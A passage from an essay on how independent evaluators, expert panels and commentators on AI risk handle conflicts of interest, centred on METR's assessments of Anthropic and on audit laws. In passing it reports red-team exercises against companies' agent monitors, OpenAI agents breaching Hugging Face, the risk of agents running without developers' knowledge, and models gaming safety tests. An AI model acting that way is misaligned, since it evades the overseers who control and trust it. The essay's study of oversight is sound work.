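The remedies that worked in other fields did so under conditions that may not hold for AI. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat an auditor's readings, and factories could not refuse the auditor assigned to them. Kahneman and Killingsworth already had data that could settle their disagreement. The success of similar remedies for AI depends on whether anyone can check an expert's report, whether experts can stop depending on the companies they assess, whether enough qualified people are free of conflicts, and whether anyone can force a company to accept scrutiny and pay for it.

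### Whether anyone can check the report

Claims about a specific weakness in a system are the easiest to check. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Employees of METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Anyone with the same access can repeat an attack to see whether it works, but no one is required to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

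Investigators without access to an AI system have to rely on records. When METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes. A second team with the same records could check METR and Redwood's reading of the logs, but not how the model would behave if run again.

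Repeat tests deter lenient reports only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose a lenient report wins an evaluator $1 million in further work, and someone rechecks one report in five, the rate at which Gujarat's engineers repeated readings. Leniency is then profitable on average unless getting caught costs the evaluator more than $5 million. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation could easily cost a firm that only audits AI companies more than $5 million. California's new certification scheme could have a similar effect if the state withdrew certificates from auditors whose findings did not hold up.

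Repeat tests help less when nobody knows what the right test is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. She writes that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on the existing tests only because training taught them to game those tests, in which case two honest evaluators could run the same test and both be wrong.

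Cotra's argument deserves some extra weight because it seems to go against the interest of her employer, METR, which would have more work if governments and companies thought audits were ready. But METR also raises money for research into better methods, so the argument isn't entirely against its interest.

Outsiders can still check a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Any reader with a copy of the survey could make the same criticism.

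Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. If each spread that risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026, the concerned forecaster would put the chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years at 97%, and the sceptic would put it at almost 100%. A reader who was undecided between them at the start and then saw ten years pass without a catastrophe should be only about 51% confident that the sceptic was right.

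Even if the concerned forecaster had expected the whole 20% risk to fall within those ten years, the reader's confidence in the sceptic should rise to only 56%. Paying experts for accuracy, as Gujarat did in its second year, would therefore do almost nothing to improve these forecasts. It could work for questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a model will be able to complete a given task.

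### Whether evaluators can stop depending on companies

METR has shown that an evaluator can refuse money from AI companies and still raise enough. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator's access to the companies is harder to replace than the companies' money.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. It is unusually frank about how METR's need for good relations with these companies affected the work. METR let any of them drop out silently, and challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR made these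 choices even though none of the four companies paid it. It stands by its conclusions, but a conflict of interest can bias a report through small, defensible choices like these.

The problem was more visible in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the company's own use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

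That figure depends on how METR did the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, the main calculation put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Readers would want to see the rest of the evidence before choosing between these numbers, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which is plausible because the missing material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

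It isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was about to list on the stock market. Faster progress might attract investors, but it might also alarm regulators. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down to correct for Anthropic's influence.

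Anthropic also stopped METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact.

### What METR has been willing to publish

The case for trusting METR is that it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody had intended (misalignment). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw evidence, which Anthropic withheld from the public, that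 led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it. The company cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after showing it the review.

A second review, published alongside the November assessment, shows what an outsider can learn from private documents. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without access to the private report, METR could not have known that the public wording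 was more reassuring than the private estimate.

In the same review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Whether METR's review influenced that decision is unknown.

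These reviews are good evidence that METR will publish conclusions a company dislikes. They also suggest that METR has not yet lost access because of its criticism, since Anthropic gave it more access in October, five months after the critical review in May. But Anthropic was much more willing to accept criticism of its arguments than publication of its data. An evaluator can explain why an argument is weak without revealing many secrets, whereas an estimate of how fast research is moving depends on secret information. The public can therefore learn that METR finds Anthropic's case unconvincing without being able to check METR's reasoning.

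Anthropic's newer terms for METR may help. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and may redact only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes these terms. The November assessment had begun in August, under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. If later reports contain much more of the evidence, the narrower rule will have made a difference.

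Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it still relies on free tokens from Anthropic and, under the new terms, on its laptops and offices too. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by buying its tokens, and METR could probably afford at least some of them, but an evaluator would still need the company's permission to see internal data.

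### Whether there are enough experts without conflicts

Evaluators who understand frontier AI tend to know the people who build it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether if it were held to the independence rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

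The comparison describes METR fairly, but many accounting firms could take over an audit, while very few organizations could take over an AI evaluation. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Recusal would have dealt with the conflict more fully, but removing even one person from such a small team would have greatly reduced its capacity.

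Panels that summarise published research can draw on more people, because their members don't need inside access or experience of testing frontier models. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel requires disclosure of conflicts of interest and allows no more than two members from the same country or institution.

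Those rules did not prevent the indirect ties to AI companies' backers that *Byline Times* reported in September 2026. Two members can work at different universities in different countries and still depend on the same donor. With so many candidates, the UN could probably have found people with fewer ties for at least some of the places. Excluding everyone whose institution had ever taken such a donor's money would have ruled out many more experts, since the same few philanthropies fund so much AI safety research.

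Recusal is easier for a panel of 40 than for METR, because the panel can keep a member away from one chapter, such as a chapter on how well companies manage risk, and still have plenty of people to write it. Recusal only works if the panel knows about members' indirect ties, so its disclosure form should cover who funds a member's employer as well as who pays the member.

The EU is stricter about ties to companies. Its AI Act created a scientific panel to advise regulators on the most capable models, and members must be independent of any provider of AI systems. Each member must publish a declaration of interests, and the European AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. But "provider" means a company or other body that develops AI and puts it on the market, so a researcher whose grants come from a philanthropist with shares in Anthropic could apparently still qualify.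 The declaration might reveal the tie.

The International AI Safety Report, which dozens of governments support, deals with industry influence by having independent experts write it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI companies can comment on drafts but don't decide what the report says. Bengio is well known for warning that AI could be catastrophic. Contributors to the first full edition, in 2025, also included Sayash Kapoor, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Including experts who disagree, as Bero and Grundy recommended for medicine, protects against a shared worldview better than a rule about company money does. But it doesn't reveal anyone's payments, so it works best alongside disclosure.

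### Whether anyone can force companies to take part

Anthropic chose to give METR access, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The other frontier AI companies are in the same position. OpenAI's promise of employee-like access is also voluntary, and any company could have left METR's spring assessment without the public finding out.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for an office and laptops would matter much less if the law guaranteed both, along with the right to enter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites US nuclear rules as a precedent for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Those rules require a power station to give government inspectors free office space and the same access as its regular employees, and forbid it to warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors therefore depend on the plant for a desk, but the plant can't take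 it away after a bad report.

Illinois comes closest to compelling audits in the United States. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of ..." (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). This wording has two weaknesses. "Retain" suggests that the company will hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. And the auditor checks compliance with the law, whose requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so a company could pass even if an expert would consider its framework inadequate.

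The EU already has a power closer to what worked in Gujarat. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. An alert from the EU's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The company neither chooses the expert nor decides whether the assessment happens. But the law applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover models they use only internally, where METR found the risks it assessed in the spring.

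Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The shortage of experts can therefore leave a model with no outside evaluation, which is an argument for training more evaluators before making conflict-of-interest rules much stricter.

Without a law, evaluators can refuse to work on bad terms. The AI Evaluator Forum takes this approach in its November 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The forum asks companies for control over publication, for several evaluators with different viewpoints, and for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman quotes that last phrase and doubts the forum's own members can live up to it.

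Anthropic's arrangements meet some of these conditions. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings and is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. But the letter says a company should not do other significant business with its evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture stands to lose sales if it finds that Claude is dangerous, much as Arthur Andersen stood to lose consulting fees from Enron. The forum can object to such an appointment but cannot prevent it.

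*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends further terms that would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A company that refused a request for information would have to explain why. If a company did not fix a serious problem, evaluators could report it to the company's board and, as the system matured, to a government body. A fixed timetable would make it much harder for a company to quit the assessments silently, because readers would notice a missing report.

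Governments could also require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A company could refuse the audit only by giving up the contract. Governments could introduce this requirement more quickly than a levy, but it wouldn't cover companies that don't sell to them. Officials would still have to stop suppliers from choosing lenient auditors.

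### Remedies for people who comment on AI risk

Most people who give opinions on AI risk write papers and articles, speak to journalists and advise politicians, rather than auditing companies or sitting on panels. They often discuss matters that nobody can test. Disclosure suits them better than a pooled fund or a ban, because they have too many employers and funders for one body to control. A useful declaration would state the amount and date of each payment, any free access to models, any shares, and the main donors to the person's employer.

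Medicine's experience suggests that many commentators would leave something out when disclosing their own ties. Unlike US drug companies, AI companies and philanthropies have no duty to report their payments, though some publish their grants. A public register of payments to researchers and policy experts would let journalists check a commentator's ties before quoting them, but journalists would still have to judge how far to discount the opinion.

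Commentators who disagree could also test each other's claims, as long as they chose questions that can be settled soon. A researcher at an AI company and one of the company's critics could agree in advance on what would count as evidence that AI agents were hiding their mistakes from users, then have a third person run the test. They couldn't test claims about the chance of human extinction by 2100 this way, so readers can only ask experts to explain their assumptions, disclose who pays them and say what evidence would change their minds.

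| Who gives the opinion | Remedies that fit | Condition still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who audit a company | A pooled fund or levy that chooses and pays the auditor; repeat tests; narrow limits on redaction | A legal right to inspect models that companies use only internally, for an auditor the company did not choose |
| Expert panels | Published declarations; recusal from particular chapters; members who disagree with one another | Rules that cover the donors behind members' employers |
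| Individual commentators | Disclosure with amounts and dates; adversarial collaboration on claims that events will soon test | A public register in which funders must report payments; for long-range forecasts, any timely way to check them |
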